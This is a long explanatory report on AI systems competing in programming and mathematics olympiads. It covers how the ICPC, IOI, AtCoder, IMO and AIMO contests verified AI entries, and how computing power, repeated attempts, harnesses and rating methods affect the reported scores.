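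A commenter on jonathanirvings's Codeforces blog raised this possibility and wondered how the AI systems would do if the judges added a few new tests. Another commenter pointed out that the ICPC doesn't reveal which test a program failed, and that the companies had made too few submissions for the trick to work. OpenAI made 20 submissions, and the eight rejections were too vague to reveal much. Both companies also published their programs, so anyone can check them for hard-coded answers.

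An advanced version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think competed remotely, starting ten minutes after the students. It solved ten problems, eight of them within 45 minutes. Lin and Cheng (2025) report in *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals* that its total time was 677 minutes, which would have earned second place among the university teams. Several copies of the model each proposed a solution, ran tests and then revised their work after seeing all the attempts.

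No university team solved Problem C, which Gemini solved within half an hour. The task was to set the valves in a network of ducts so that every reservoir filled as quickly as possible. A duct could be partly open, so there were infinitely many settings. Gemini gave each reservoir a weight, or priority. For any fixed weights, a program can find the setting with the greatest weighted flow by solving small parts of the network and combining the answers, a technique called dynamic programming.

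The remaining step was to choose the weights. When they add up to one, the best possible flow into the worst-served reservoir equals the smallest value that the maximum weighted flow can take as the weights vary, by the minimax theorem. The program therefore searches for the weights that give this value. The maximum weighted flow is a bowl-shaped function of the weights, so the program can compare two points, discard the range beyond the higher one, and repeat until it reaches the minimum.

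This was an impressive solution, but the best human team solved every problem except C, including the two that Gemini missed.

### What the ICPC confirmed

Lin and Cheng's announcement ends with a note that the ICPC had confirmed Google's solutions as complete and accepted, but that its review did not cover the system, the processes or the underlying model. The IMO's president had given a confirmation similar to the ICPC's two months earlier. Google itself vouched for how its system had produced the ICPC solutions. Bill Poucher, the ICPC's executive director, also congratulated Google on "gold-level results".

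The ICPC's wording about OpenAI suggests closer involvement, but it is vague. Commenters on jonathanirvings's blog quoted a statement that OpenAI's models had solved the problems "under ICPC oversight", and one wondered what that involved. They also quoted a description of a special AI test environment connected to the local judge, and a remark that the OpenAI team was "not limited by the more restrictive Championship environment". In the Championship environment, each student team has to share one computer.

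One commenter concluded that OpenAI had arranged a much better starting position than Google. The quotations don't prove this, since Google's system also ran many copies at once on its own hardware, but they are a good reason not to infer too much from the difference between the scores of 12 and 10. The two companies used different environments, and the ICPC did not certify that their resources were equal.

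Another commenter found it suspicious that OpenAI's system had spent longer on some ordinary problems than on Problem C. A third replied that this made sense if separate copies had worked on all the problems at once. Settling the matter would have required more than the judge's verdicts, such as a public record of the run.

Comparisons with ICPC medals also have to account for time, which separates teams that solve the same number of problems. In the final standings (ICPC, 2025), the fourth-place team won gold with nine problems solved, but the teams from seventh to 13th place also solved nine. Ficek and colleagues later tested two NVIDIA models on the same problems and treated nine solutions as the gold threshold, which both models reached, with averages of 9.4 and 9.6 after repeated attempts. But a team that solved nine problems slowly could have finished outside the medals.

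There has been no World Finals since then at which to repeat the test. ICPC has scheduled the next one, which has 2026 in its name, for 4 to 9 April 2027 in Dubai.

### The honour system at the IOI

OpenAI entered the IOI in 2024 and finished in the 49th percentile, narrowly missing a bronze medal. A year later its system ranked sixth against 330 students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest*.

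AI companies could take part in the 2025 IOI on site or online. One company ran its system at the contest in Sucre, Bolivia, where staff could check that it had no internet access. The others took part online, starting an hour after the students. In the minutes of its International Committee, IOI (2025) describes online participation as "verified only by the honour system". Online entrants could say that they had kept to the students' limits on time and submissions, but had to add that nobody had verified or supervised the run for human involvement.

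OpenAI's sixth place came from the online track, so its score is not in much doubt, but outsiders have to take OpenAI's word that it had no human help.

Committee members had seen the trouble at the IMO two weeks earlier and didn't want AI results to take attention from the students. They let companies publish results only with the IOI's approval and at least a week after the closing ceremony. The announcements also couldn't mention other AI companies. This rule probably prevented some boasting, but it made the results harder to compare. Companies didn't have to publish their scores, so one that did badly could keep its result private.

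The number of companies that entered is uncertain because the IOI's records disagree. *Minutes of the Meetings* (2025), from the assembly of national delegations, lists one company on site and four elsewhere, while the committee's minutes list two elsewhere. The companies paid to take part, and the treasurer told the committee that the sums were substantial but confidential. OpenAI was also one of the IOI's new sponsors.

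Many delegates were angry that they had not been told about the AI contest, and the IOI's president apologised. In a straw poll, however, a solid majority were "mostly okay" with letting it go ahead the next day. The organisers might have avoided some of the anger by explaining the arrangements before everyone arrived.

It is unclear whether the IOI held another official AI contest in 2026. According to the IOI's minutes, its president said in February that he intended to hold one, but the secretary pointed out that the committee had not agreed. The committee then set up a working group, and one member said it would need a clear plan by June.

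NVIDIA's run during the August contest used the IOI's own submission platform. This must have required some cooperation from the organisers, and Ficek and colleagues thank the IOI for its time and support. But the run was unofficial and unsupervised, so NVIDIA's score did not come from an official AI track, whatever the IOI arranged with other companies.

### NVIDIA's 535.4 points

NVIDIA's system scored 535.4 out of 600. People's Daily's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026) reports that the top student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27. The gold medal cutoff was 361.12, and IOI (2026) lists 31 gold medallists among 375 contestants. Ficek and colleagues believe this was the first time an AI system had outscored the top student on an IOI problem set.

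For each problem, the system wrote up to 200 programs, chose ten that differed from one another and submitted them to the automatic judge. It then used the subtask scores to guide the next batch. If one program solved the small cases and another handled a special type of input, the system could try to combine their ideas. After five rounds, it had used all 50 submissions that a student is allowed. In the last round, it chose its ten submissions from 1,000 programs.

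No student could write 1,000 programs before choosing ten, and NVIDIA used up to 760 specialised processors at once. Ficek and colleagues therefore describe the result as a comparison under the same time and submission limits, but with unequal resources.

They also repeated the test five times after the contest, using a more general version of the procedure. The scores ranged from 495.0 to 545.8 and averaged 521.7. At least one of these runs would have finished just behind Xu. A system like NVIDIA's would therefore usually, but not always, have beaten the best student that year.

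Some of a machine's advantage comes from writing code faster. Xu told Raxmatullayeva (2026), in *From code to reasoning*, that he and other contestants spent more than two of the five hours turning their solutions into code. A language model can write a draft in minutes, which leaves more time for testing and new ideas. Speed is a real advantage in programming, but because of it, a 37-point lead over Xu doesn't measure problem-solving alone.

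### The same tasks under other rules

After the IOI releases its tasks and official tests, anyone can use them to evaluate a model. Vals AI's *IOI* (2026) uses the 18 tasks from the last three olympiads. Each model works in an isolated environment with the task files and a C++ compiler, but no internet access. It can test its program on the sample inputs and its own tests. Unlike a student, it gets no score until it has finished, so it must decide for itself when the program is good enough.

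By 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had both scored 100% across all three years. Gemini cost an average of $5.31 per task and GPT-6 Astra $6.50, and both took about half an hour or less. Both reached these scores without the 50 submissions and accompanying feedback that NVIDIA used.

Vals AI says that developers had finished training these models before the 2026 tasks came out, though outsiders can't check this. Many of the models did worse on the 2026 tasks than on the older ones, which could mean that the new tasks were harder or that the models had seen the older ones. The test is now saturated for the two leading models.

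A less favourable set-up can produce much lower scores. In *How Prompt Style Affects AI Accuracy and Speed in Competitive Programming*, Alarifi and Alam (2026) ran GPT-5.5 on three IOI tasks at a medium level of reasoning. The model gave one answer each time and could not revise it. It scored above the average contestant on one task and below on the other two, and it scored below the gold medallists' average on all three.

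The researchers also had GPT-5.5 write nine versions of each task's instructions in different styles, and ran each version nine times. On a task about prisoners passing messages, the average score ranged from 57.7 to 79.4 across versions. This was the only one of the three IOI tasks on which wording had a statistically significant effect after the researchers corrected for testing several tasks. The official scoring was the same throughout, so automatic judging is not enough to make two published IOI scores comparable.

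### AtCoder, 2025 and 2026

AtCoder announced a "Humans vs AI" match for the 2025 heuristic final, part of its annual finals in Japan, with OpenAI as both sponsor and competitor. OpenAI's system competed in the same event as the human contestants, with the public watching, and led for much of the ten-hour contest. Przemysław Dębiak, a Polish programmer and former OpenAI employee who competes as Psyho, eventually overtook it and won, leaving the system in second place. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* reports that Dębiak was exhausted, having hardly slept during three days of contests.

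OpenAI's system lost that lead in 2025 but won in July 2026. According to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026), the system won easily, even though the organisers chose a heuristic problem that they thought would favour people. Dębiak guessed that people would have needed at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

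AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic* (2026) set no penalty for resubmitting but required at least five minutes between submissions. A system therefore couldn't submit thousands of entries and keep the best, although it could still compare any number of them on its own hardware.

The algorithm final followed the next day. AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* (2026) lists five problems, worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all five for 8,300 points, while the best human score was 4,300. Nobody else solved the third or fifth problem, so the top human contestant must have solved the other three.

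After two hours, OpenAI's system had made several failed attempts at the fourth and fifth problems, and it took about three hours to solve the fourth. Each wrong attempt added only five minutes to its penalty time, which, as in the ICPC, matters only when scores are tied. The system therefore risked little by continuing to guess.

Borys Minaiev, a former ICPC world champion who works at OpenAI, said the system was a model comparable to GPT-5.6 with a small harness that let it use more computing power during the contest. The system had no internet access. He thought OpenAI could not have solved most of these problems six months earlier.

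OpenAI also sponsored the 2026 event, which offered 600,000 yen to anyone who could beat the AI and finish first. Sponsorship makes clear rules about hardware and human help important, but AtCoder's results are still the hardest in this section to dismiss. The sponsorship gives little reason to doubt the score, because AtCoder's own system judged the programs and the human finalists faced the same problems at the same time.

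### How developers estimate a Codeforces rating

Codeforces ratings are similar to Elo, a rating system first used in chess. If contestant A has rating Ra and contestant B has rating Rb, A's expected score against B is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rb − Ra)/400)).

In a programming contest, the expected score E is roughly the probability that A finishes above B. If their ratings are equal, E is 0.5. If A's rating is 400 points higher, the exponent is −1 and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. An 800-point difference gives about 0.99.

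A developer can use the same formula to estimate a model's rating without entering a contest. For *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025), OpenAI ran models on problems from past contests in the site's top division and calculated where each model's score would have ranked among the human contestants. It then looked for the rating that made those rankings most likely, given the contestants' own ratings. The estimates were 808 for GPT-4o, 1,673 for o1 and 2,724 for o3.

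These estimates depend on how developers count time and rejected submissions. In a typical Codeforces round, a problem is worth fewer points the longer a contestant takes, and each rejected submission lowers the score further. Suppose a problem starts at 1,000 points and loses four points a minute and 50 points for each rejection. Someone who solves it after an hour without a rejection gets 760. A model that solves it in five minutes after three rejections gets 830, or 980 if the developer ignores the rejections. Differences like these across several problems can move a model past many contestants.

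For each problem a model solved, OpenAI assigned the median score of people who had solved that problem after the same number of failed attempts, instead of using the model's actual speed. This avoided rewarding the model for fast hardware while still penalising wrong submissions. OpenAI noted that o3's rating would have been higher if it had counted the model's real thinking time and assumed enough processors to run all the attempts at once. The estimate of 2,724 is therefore fairly conservative about speed, but another developer could calculate a "Codeforces rating" under different assumptions.

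Small changes in rank affect the estimated rating most near the top. If everyone in a contest is rated 2,400, a model that finishes above 90% of them has an estimated rating of about 2,780 (2,400 + 400 × log₁₀(0.9/0.1)). If it finishes above 95%, the estimate is about 2,910. A model that always finishes first has no finite best estimate, because a higher rating would always make first place more likely. The method therefore works badly for models that beat everyone, as OpenAI's did at AtCoder.

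Published ratings have continued to rise. In February 2026, Google gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a rating of 3,455. If this were on the same scale as OpenAI's estimate for o3, Gemini would have an expected score of about 0.985 against o3. But the comparison is only rough, because the two companies made their estimates separately and over a year apart.

A rating for a company's strongest set-up doesn't guarantee that its product will perform as well. In September 2025, a commenter on jonathanirvings's blog complained that the model OpenAI offers subscribers had failed for more than 40 minutes to solve the first problem of a recent top-division round. That's only an anecdote. A live rating from a public account would be better evidence than either the complaint or a simulated contest.

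### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro avoids some of these difficulties by reporting how many problems a model solves. Its problems come from Codeforces, the ICPC and the IOI, and olympiad medallists sort them by the type of reasoning required. In the first results, from June 2025, the best model solved 53% of the medium problems on a single attempt without tools, and no model solved any of the hard ones.

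The medallists also read the failed programs and found that the models wrote code and applied standard methods well, but struggled with problems that needed an unusual observation or careful treatment of many cases. The models often gave confident explanations for wrong answers. At the time, sceptics could reasonably cite these findings as evidence that high Codeforces ratings overstated the models' reasoning ability.

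Ficek and colleagues (2026) tested several models with downloadable weights and found that the best, GLM 5.2, solved 83.8% of the problems on a single attempt. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 78.2%, and OpenAI's older gpt-oss-120b 66.4%. These figures combine all difficulty levels, so they don't show how many hard problems each model solved. But OpenAI's system has since solved AtCoder problems that none of the human finalists could, so "zero on hard problems" no longer describes what AI can do.

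### When contestants use AI

Ratings and rankings are useful comparisons only if the contestants did their own work. Codeforces restricted the use of AI in its contests in September 2024. Contestants could use it to translate a problem or get minor help with code, but not to work out the solution or write its main logic. This rule is hard to enforce when people compete at home, because a contestant can read an AI system's solution on another device and retype it.

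Giorgio Audrito, who leads Italy's IOI team, told Raxmatullayeva that AI had made online contests particularly difficult to run and that organisers were still adapting. His comments show that organisers are worried, but not how many contestants cheat or how much the ratings have changed.

The likely direction of the error depends on who is cheating. Suppose someone with a rating of 1,400 starts submitting answers from a model that performs at 2,700. Until the rating catches up, honest contestants lose to an apparently weak opponent and their ratings fall. A developer who inserts a model into this contest will underestimate it, because it will also rank below some apparently weak opponents. Once the cheat's rating reaches 2,700, that error mostly disappears, but honest contestants may still have lower ratings than they deserve. A rating of 2,400 could then represent more skill than it did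 a few years ago.

Older contests give a more reliable human baseline because their contestants had weaker AI to help them, but their problems are more likely to be in a model's training data. A developer who wants both new problems and a human baseline without AI help does better with a supervised final, such as those held by the IOI, the ICPC and AtCoder, than with an open online round.

Supervised contestants can still use AI to prepare, and they should be able to. Xu told Raxmatullayeva that studying how AI systems approach problems had given him new ideas for solving them. If other students do the same, the human baseline may rise as well.

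## Computing power, tools and number of attempts

NVIDIA's system had the same nine hours as the students for the six problems of the 2026 IMO, but it used an average of more than 500 specialised processors (GPUs) at once. Moshkov and colleagues report that the run took about 4,800 GPU-hours, equivalent to one GPU working for about 200 days.

A company can do more computing within a time limit by adding processors, which gives it an advantage over a student working under the same limit. It mostly uses the extra processors to make more attempts at each problem.

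### How the odds grow with repeated attempts

The calculation for six students with a 20% chance each, 1 − 0.8⁶, works for any number of independent attempts. If a model has a probability p of solving a problem on one attempt, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a solver has a 2% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that 50 attempts all fail is 0.98^50, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@50) is about 64%. With a 10% chance per attempt, pass@50 is about 99.5%. A student with a 2% chance of solving a problem would probably leave the exam without solving it, but a system that runs 50 copies of an equally weak solver will probably have a correct solution among its attempts.

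The formula overestimates the chance that a real model will succeed with repeated attempts, because a model that misreads a problem once is likely to misread it again. Using an average p for a whole exam is also misleading. If a model has a 10% chance on half the problems and no chance on the others, its average is 5%, and the formula predicts that it will solve 92% of the problems in 50 attempts. It will solve just under 50%, because more attempts don't help with the other half.

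Moshkov and colleagues saw this effect on 30 practice problems. With 128 attempts per problem from one version of NVIDIA's model, their automatic checker accepted a proof for 13 problems. Doubling the attempts added only one more. A differently trained version could solve problems that the first almost never did. Adding 64 attempts per problem from this version to the original 128 took roughly as much computing as the doubling, but raised the total to 15. The best proofs from the mixed set scored 159 points over the 30 problems, compared with 139 for the doubled attempts.

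### Finding the right attempt

A correct solution among 50 attempts is useful only if something can pick it out. In a final-answer contest, the system can submit the most common answer. In a programming contest, it can submit several programs and let the judge test them, so the limit on submissions matters a great deal.

OpenAI measured this effect at the 2024 IOI. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* describes a system, o1-ioi, that wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask. It also wrote 256 test inputs, grouped the programs that gave identical outputs on all of them, and ranked the groups by a learned score and their test results. It then submitted up to 50 programs per problem, the same limit students had.

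The programs OpenAI's method selected earned 213 points. Fifty programs chosen at random would have earned 156 on average. With a limit of 10,000 submissions per problem, the score would have been 362.14, just above the gold cutoff of about 360. The same model therefore fell short of a bronze medal or reached gold depending on how many programs it could submit. The selection method closed only a little over a quarter of the gap between the random-choice score and the score under the relaxed limit.

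Better selection can recover more. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's downloadable model gpt-oss-120b write up to 5,000 programs for each subtask of the 2025 IOI. They also grouped the programs by behaviour, but then had the model compare programs from different groups in pairs, and submitted those from the groups with the most wins first. Under the 50-submission limit, the score rose from 332 with 50 candidates per subtask to 447 with 5,000, above the gold cutoff of 438.3. Choosing at random from the 5,000 scored only 300, less than the 332 achieved with 50 candidates.

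The judge's feedback also helps a system write better programs. Ficek and colleagues tested the larger of their two general-purpose programming systems on the 2025 IOI in five rounds of ten submissions per problem. Its average score rose from 344 after the first round to 502 after the fifth. On the 2025 ICPC problems, the average number solved rose only from 9.0 to 9.6. They suggest that the ICPC's verdicts, which only accept or reject a program, give the system less information than the IOI's subtask scores.

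The ICPC sets no fixed limit on submissions, and its time penalties only break ties, so they do little to stop a machine from guessing. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) reports that a small NVIDIA model solved ten of the 12 problems, eight of them within 100 submissions. The contest lasts 300 minutes, but a problem accepted on the hundredth submission would add 1,980 penalty minutes for the rejections alone.

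NVIDIA chose a weaker model for the 2026 IOI so it could make more attempts. It stored the model's numbers less precisely, which made the model 3.7 times as fast but lowered its score for a single attempt at the 2025 tasks from 59.4% to 52.8%. NVIDIA judged this worthwhile for a system that writes up to 1,800 programs per problem, though it might not be for a user who wants one answer.

### What NVIDIA's IMO proofs cost

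The IMO has no automatic judge for proofs written in ordinary language, so NVIDIA's system had to check its own proofs. Three versions of the model each responded to eight different prompts 16 times, producing 384 first attempts per problem. The prompts covered different approaches, such as breaking the problem into smaller results or looking for counterexamples. Each proof then received 16 model judgments, for a total of over 6,000 per problem before any revision.

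If no proof won all 16 votes, the system revised the most promising ones in batches of 192, using the judges' criticisms. It could repeat this until it had completed eight rounds or run out of time. A final panel of models gave each surviving proof 48 more marks and chose which to submit.

Requiring a unanimous vote makes sense only for a system that can make many attempts. Moshkov and colleagues tested the rule on 300 difficult proofs, using three models from other companies to decide which were correct. The rule accepted about 1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. Requiring only 14 votes out of 16 would have rejected 59% of the correct proofs but accepted 17% of the incorrect ones. A student who threw away four out of five correct solutions would do very badly, but a system can compensate by making more attempts. If one attempt in ten is correct and the checker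 accepts a fifth of those, each attempt has a 2% chance of producing an accepted, correct proof. With 384 independent attempts, at least one such proof is almost certain.

The amount of computation varied greatly between problems. The table gives the tokens (words and parts of words that a model generates) and GPU-hours used by the time the submitted proof was ready, and the totals when work on the problem stopped.

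| Problem | Official points | Tokens to proof | GPU-hours to proof | GPU-hours in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5.6 million | 12 | 459 |
| 2 | 7 | 227 million | 479 | 670 |
| 3 | 1 | 106 million | 241 | 1,388 |
| 4 | 7 | 20 million | 43 | 487 |
| 5 | 7 | 36 million | 77 | 534 |
| 6 | 1 | 312 million | 613 | 1,246 |
| All six | 30 | 707 million | 1,464 | 4,785 |

The whole run generated 2.31 billion tokens. The system produced all six proofs it submitted within the first 100 minutes of the two sessions and did not improve any of them in the remaining time. Some of the later work only finished a round already in progress, but on Problems 3 and 6 the system kept searching until the deadline because no proof had won a unanimous vote. The better attempt at Problem 6, made after the deadline, took another 890 GPU-hours.

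### Same model, different harness

Some of the largest measured effects come from changing the harness, the software that prompts a model, runs its attempts and checks them. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (Huang and Yang, 2025) compares its method of repeatedly checking and revising proofs with selecting the best of 32 solutions. With selection, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok 4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. With checking and revising, each model solved five of the six problems.

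The *AutoFyn Technical Report* gives newer figures, from the 2026 IMO, for models in their providers' coding agents and in the AutoFyn harness. In each round of AutoFyn, separate agents plan, write and review proofs, and a search for counterexamples tests specific claims. The next round starts with only a short record of what has worked and failed, so that hours of old text don't distract the model.

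| Model | Provider's agent | AutoFyn | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.0 | 42.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28.0 | 34.7 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 23.3 | 29.7 | 6.3 |
| GLM 5.2 | 20.7 | 32.0 | 11.3 |

The bottom three models averaged below the gold cutoff of 29 in their providers' agents and above it in AutoFyn. Each average covers three runs, so one lucky run probably doesn't explain the difference. But the researchers built AutoFyn themselves, and they acknowledge that the harnesses differed in running time, tools and access to stored information. The comparison therefore shows that the set-up as a whole affects scores, but it doesn't show which part produced the gain.

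Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that on long tasks the harness often affects performance more than the choice between models of similar ability. The AutoFyn results fit this claim for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, which were about five points apart in either harness, while changing the harness moved each model's score by more than six points. The claim doesn't hold for models that are further apart, since GLM 5.2 in the better harness still scored eight points below GPT-5.6 Sol in the worse one.

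A good harness can also make a downloadable model competitive with the best closed ones. *Humanize Olympiad Agents* (2026) reports that the open model Kimi K3 trailed GPT-5.6 on most contests when both ran in OpenAI's coding agent. In the study's own harness, Kimi K3 earned full marks on the 2026 IMO, IOI and physics olympiad. The harness also solved all 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of university contest problems that require proofs in Lean. Four models called directly, without tools, each solved at most three of a sample of 50. A likely reason for the gap is that a model working alone can't see Lean's error messages and try again.

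### Gold for 12 cents

Cline looked for the cheapest way to reach a gold-medal score on the 2026 IMO problems. It reported that DeepSeek V4 Flash, a model with downloadable weights, scored 30 points for $0.12, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 42 for $3.23, and Claude Fable 5 scored 41 for $17.20. NVIDIA's official run would have cost about $24,000 if each processor cost $5 an hour to rent.

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 scored these proofs without being told which model had written them, and Gemini 3.1 Pro settled disagreements. No human marked the proofs. DeepSeek's 30 points comprised 21 for three complete solutions and partial credit of four, three and two points on the other problems. If official markers gave two points fewer than the AI judges, as they did for NVIDIA, DeepSeek would have 28, one point short of gold.

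The price also understates what it cost to get the score. Cline ran each model several times and kept the best score on each problem, but gave the price of only the single best run. If DeepSeek needed five similar runs to collect its 30 points, the real cost was about 60 cents, which is still very cheap.

The result for GPT-5.6 Sol is more convincing, because all six of its solutions were complete and the AutoFyn researchers obtained the same score with human review. The evidence is even stronger for programming. Gemini 4 Argon earned full marks in Vals AI's tests, which works out at about $32 for a six-task IOI, and the official test cases decided the score. Although the exact price of an IMO gold is uncertain, top contest scores no longer require large amounts of computing hardware.

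### What the developers disclosed

Few of the companies behind the best-known results have published enough for anyone to work out the cost. A dash in the table means the main published accounts don't give the information.

| Result | Tools | Internet | Computing power | Attempts, selection and human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, IMO 2025 | None | No | — | — |
| Google, IMO 2025 | None | — | — | Staff supplied general hints and a set of worked solutions; number of attempts — |
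| OpenAI, ICPC 2025 | Ran code | No | — | A model chose the 20 submissions; number of programs written — |
| Google, ICPC 2025 | Ran code | — | — | Several copies shared their attempts; total number — |
| Huawei, IMO 2026 | Algebra and geometry software | — | — | — |
| Xiaohongshu, IMO 2026 | Tools to check and improve proofs | — | — | No human intervention; number of attempts — |
| NVIDIA, IMO 2026 | None | No | 4,785 GPU-hours | 384 first attempts per problem; models chose |
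| OpenAI, AtCoder algorithm final 2026 | — | No | More than usual, no figure | — |
| NVIDIA, IOI 2026 | Ran code | No | Up to 760 processors | Up to 1,800 programs per problem; software and models chose |

NVIDIA is the only company in the table with figures for computing power. It sells the processors, so it has less reason than the others to play down how many it used. The blank for Xiaohongshu is a particular problem because Chen reports that its model is the lightest of a family of three. Without knowing how many attempts the harness made, readers can't tell whether a fairly small model can earn a perfect score with little computing power.

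AI companies disclosed some details only when asked. When OpenAI and Google announced their ICPC results, Willison could not determine whether the models had been able to run the code they wrote. Ten days later, an OpenAI researcher confirmed that OpenAI's had. Samadi and colleagues note that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing power or method behind its sixth place at the 2025 IOI. The organisers gave it little reason to do so. According to IOI committee minutes from July 2025, they had signed no agreements with the AI companies and had protocols only for the one taking part on site.

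The 2026 IOAI rules require companies to declare internet access, code execution, search tools, multiple agents, private tools and any human-written prompts or harness. The organisers also expect companies to publish the time, tokens and dollars each model used, partly to help rank models with equal scores.

### What each limit tests

Someone who wants to know what AI can do at any price may not care about the blanks. A proof that took a thousand processors to find is still correct, and what is expensive this year may be cheap the next. OpenAI made a similar argument when it wrote that the score of 362 with 10,000 submissions demonstrated its model's "potential". By February 2025, its newer model o3 had scored 395.64 on the same IOI problems with 50 submissions per problem, chosen from about 1,000 programs. In this case, the score without the submission limit was a good guide to what a later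 model would score under the limit.

But the 10,000 submissions depended on the IOI's hidden tests to pick out the correct programs. A company writing new software has no such tests, so it would be left with thousands of programs and no sure way to choose between them. The limit of 50 submissions therefore tests how well a system can recognise its own correct work, which is also useful outside contests.

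A time limit tests whether a developer can get an answer quickly with whatever hardware it owns, but it is a poor measure of efficiency. A limit on computing power or cost shows what a customer could afford and allows a fairer comparison between two systems. Banning tools and the internet tests what the model can do unaided, which is closest to the rules for students at the IMO. If people aren't allowed to choose between answers or give hints during the run, the score measures what the system can do on its own.

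A failure despite generous resources is also informative. On Problem 3 of the 2026 IMO, a better model succeeded after hundreds of attempts by a weaker one were not enough. NVIDIA's system used nearly 1,400 GPU-hours on the problem and earned one point. The three weaker models in the AutoFyn study did not solve it in any of their 18 runs, with either harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved it, and Cline paid $3.23 for that model's answers to the whole exam.

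## Contests in which the organisers test the AI systems

In the AI Mathematical Olympiad (AIMO) Prize, the organisers hold the problems, fix the hardware, run the entrants' programs and score the answers. This comes close to the controlled test that Terence Tao asked for in 2025. At the IMO, ICPC and IOI, by contrast, the companies ran their own systems on their own hardware, so outsiders mostly had to trust them to follow the rules. Tao and Timothy Gowers, both Fields medallists, sit on the AIMO Prize's advisory committee, and the trading firm XTX Markets funds the prize.

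### How the AIMO Prize works

The organisers have held three smaller contests, called progress prizes, on Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. alphai.cz's *From solving word problems to proof juries* (2026) compares their rules, which have changed in detail but follow the same steps:

1. The organisers prepare new problems and keep them secret. Every answer is a whole number, so software can mark it.
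2. Each team picks an approved model with downloadable weights and may train it further on its own hardware.
3. The team uploads its program to Kaggle, which runs it without internet access, on fixed hardware and within a fixed time.
4. A public leaderboard shows each program's score on one set of 50 problems while the contest is open.
5. A second set of 50 problems decides the final ranking on the private leaderboard.
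6. The winners publish their solutions.

These rules prevent most of the tricks on Tao's list. A team cannot add processors, look up answers or give its system a hint halfway through. It also cannot use a closed model such as GPT-5.5, which nobody outside OpenAI can upload.

The $5 million grand prize has separate conditions. NVIDIA's result at the 2026 IMO met the required gold-medal standard, and Moshkov and colleagues have released the models used. But the prize also requires the AIMO Prize organisers to have approved the competition.

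### Three progress prizes

| | First (2024) | Second (2025) | Third (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty | School contests such as AIME | National olympiads | National olympiads to IMO |
| Hardware | One P100 or two T4 GPUs | Four L4 GPUs | One H100 GPU |
| Time for 50 problems | 9 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| Teams | 1,161 | Over 2,200 | Over 4,000 |
| Top score | 29 | 34 | Below 47 |

The first winner, Numina, received $131,072, according to ANP's *First AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize Won By Team Numina*. Numina trained a small DeepSeek model on about 860,000 worked solutions, then on 70,000 that used Python. For each problem, its program started 48 attempts, ran the code in each up to four times and submitted the most common answer.

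The organisers of the second contest wanted problems that brute force and guesswork would not solve, according to the announcement quoted in Rute's *2nd AIMO Progress Prize* (2024). A team from NVIDIA won with 34 points and gave its $262,144 to charity (NVIDIA, *Math Test?*). The team trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2.2 million solutions generated by DeepSeek-R1. Its program could make up to 16 attempts at a problem but stopped once the first four or five finished attempts agreed, which left more time for harder problems. NVIDIA had also developed a way for a model to compare complete solutions and choose the best, but left it out of the winning program because it was too slow. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) describes the method and the release of the team's code, models and training data.

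By the third contest, teams could start from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, a much stronger model than either earlier winner had used. The top leaderboard score had reached 38 out of 50 by 1 December 2025, according to *Kaggle, 38/50 already via open models, $2M prize fund*, by a former member of the Lean forum (Deleted User 968128, 2025). The organisers offered about $1.6 million extra for a score of 47. The best leaderboard score was 46 in April 2026, and Nakago (2026) reports in *Easy to Guess, Hard to Verify* that nobody reached 47. alphai.cz lists Exalted Joseph first among the leading teams.

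An entrant's experiments, reported in *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026), suggest that the choice of model mattered most. Without further training, gpt-oss-120b averaged 39.3 points over 21 runs. It made up to eight attempts at each problem, with an average of under six minutes per problem. Nitarach tried different instructions, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but none reliably raised the score. A smaller OpenAI model averaged 31.0 with the same number of attempts. With 32 attempts it scored only 26, because each attempt had less time. Scores from different years aren't a reliable measure of progress, since the problems became harder and the hardware more powerful, but a free model with no special training had overtaken the previous year's winner despite the harder problems.

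The organisers also ran some models themselves, and gpt-oss-120b beat NVIDIA's smaller Nemotron-Cascade 2 however many attempts the models had, from one to 100. NVIDIA had advertised Nemotron-Cascade 2's gold-medal performance on the 2025 IMO. That claim concerned proofs, so the AIMO result doesn't refute it, but the organisers' test was more useful for choosing a model for short-answer problems.

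### Luck and copying on the leaderboard

Nitarach's best score on the public leaderboard was 42, nearly three points above the average for the same program. Each run had an estimated 5.6% chance of reaching that score. Nitarach made 42 submissions, so a program that never improved would have had about a 91% chance of reaching it at least once (1 − 0.944⁴²). A team that kept the version with the best public score might have chosen it because of a lucky run.

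The private leaderboard reduces this problem by testing programs on different problems. Nakago, who competed for the Japanese company Sakana AI, reports that the rankings changed a lot when the final scores came out. But the private leaderboard can't remove luck from the final run. Nakago estimates that if 200 teams entered a program with a fairly low average and widely varying scores, about four would reach 45. A steadier program with a higher average would have almost no chance of beating all of them. The contest therefore rewarded taking risks, and the winning program may not have been the best one.

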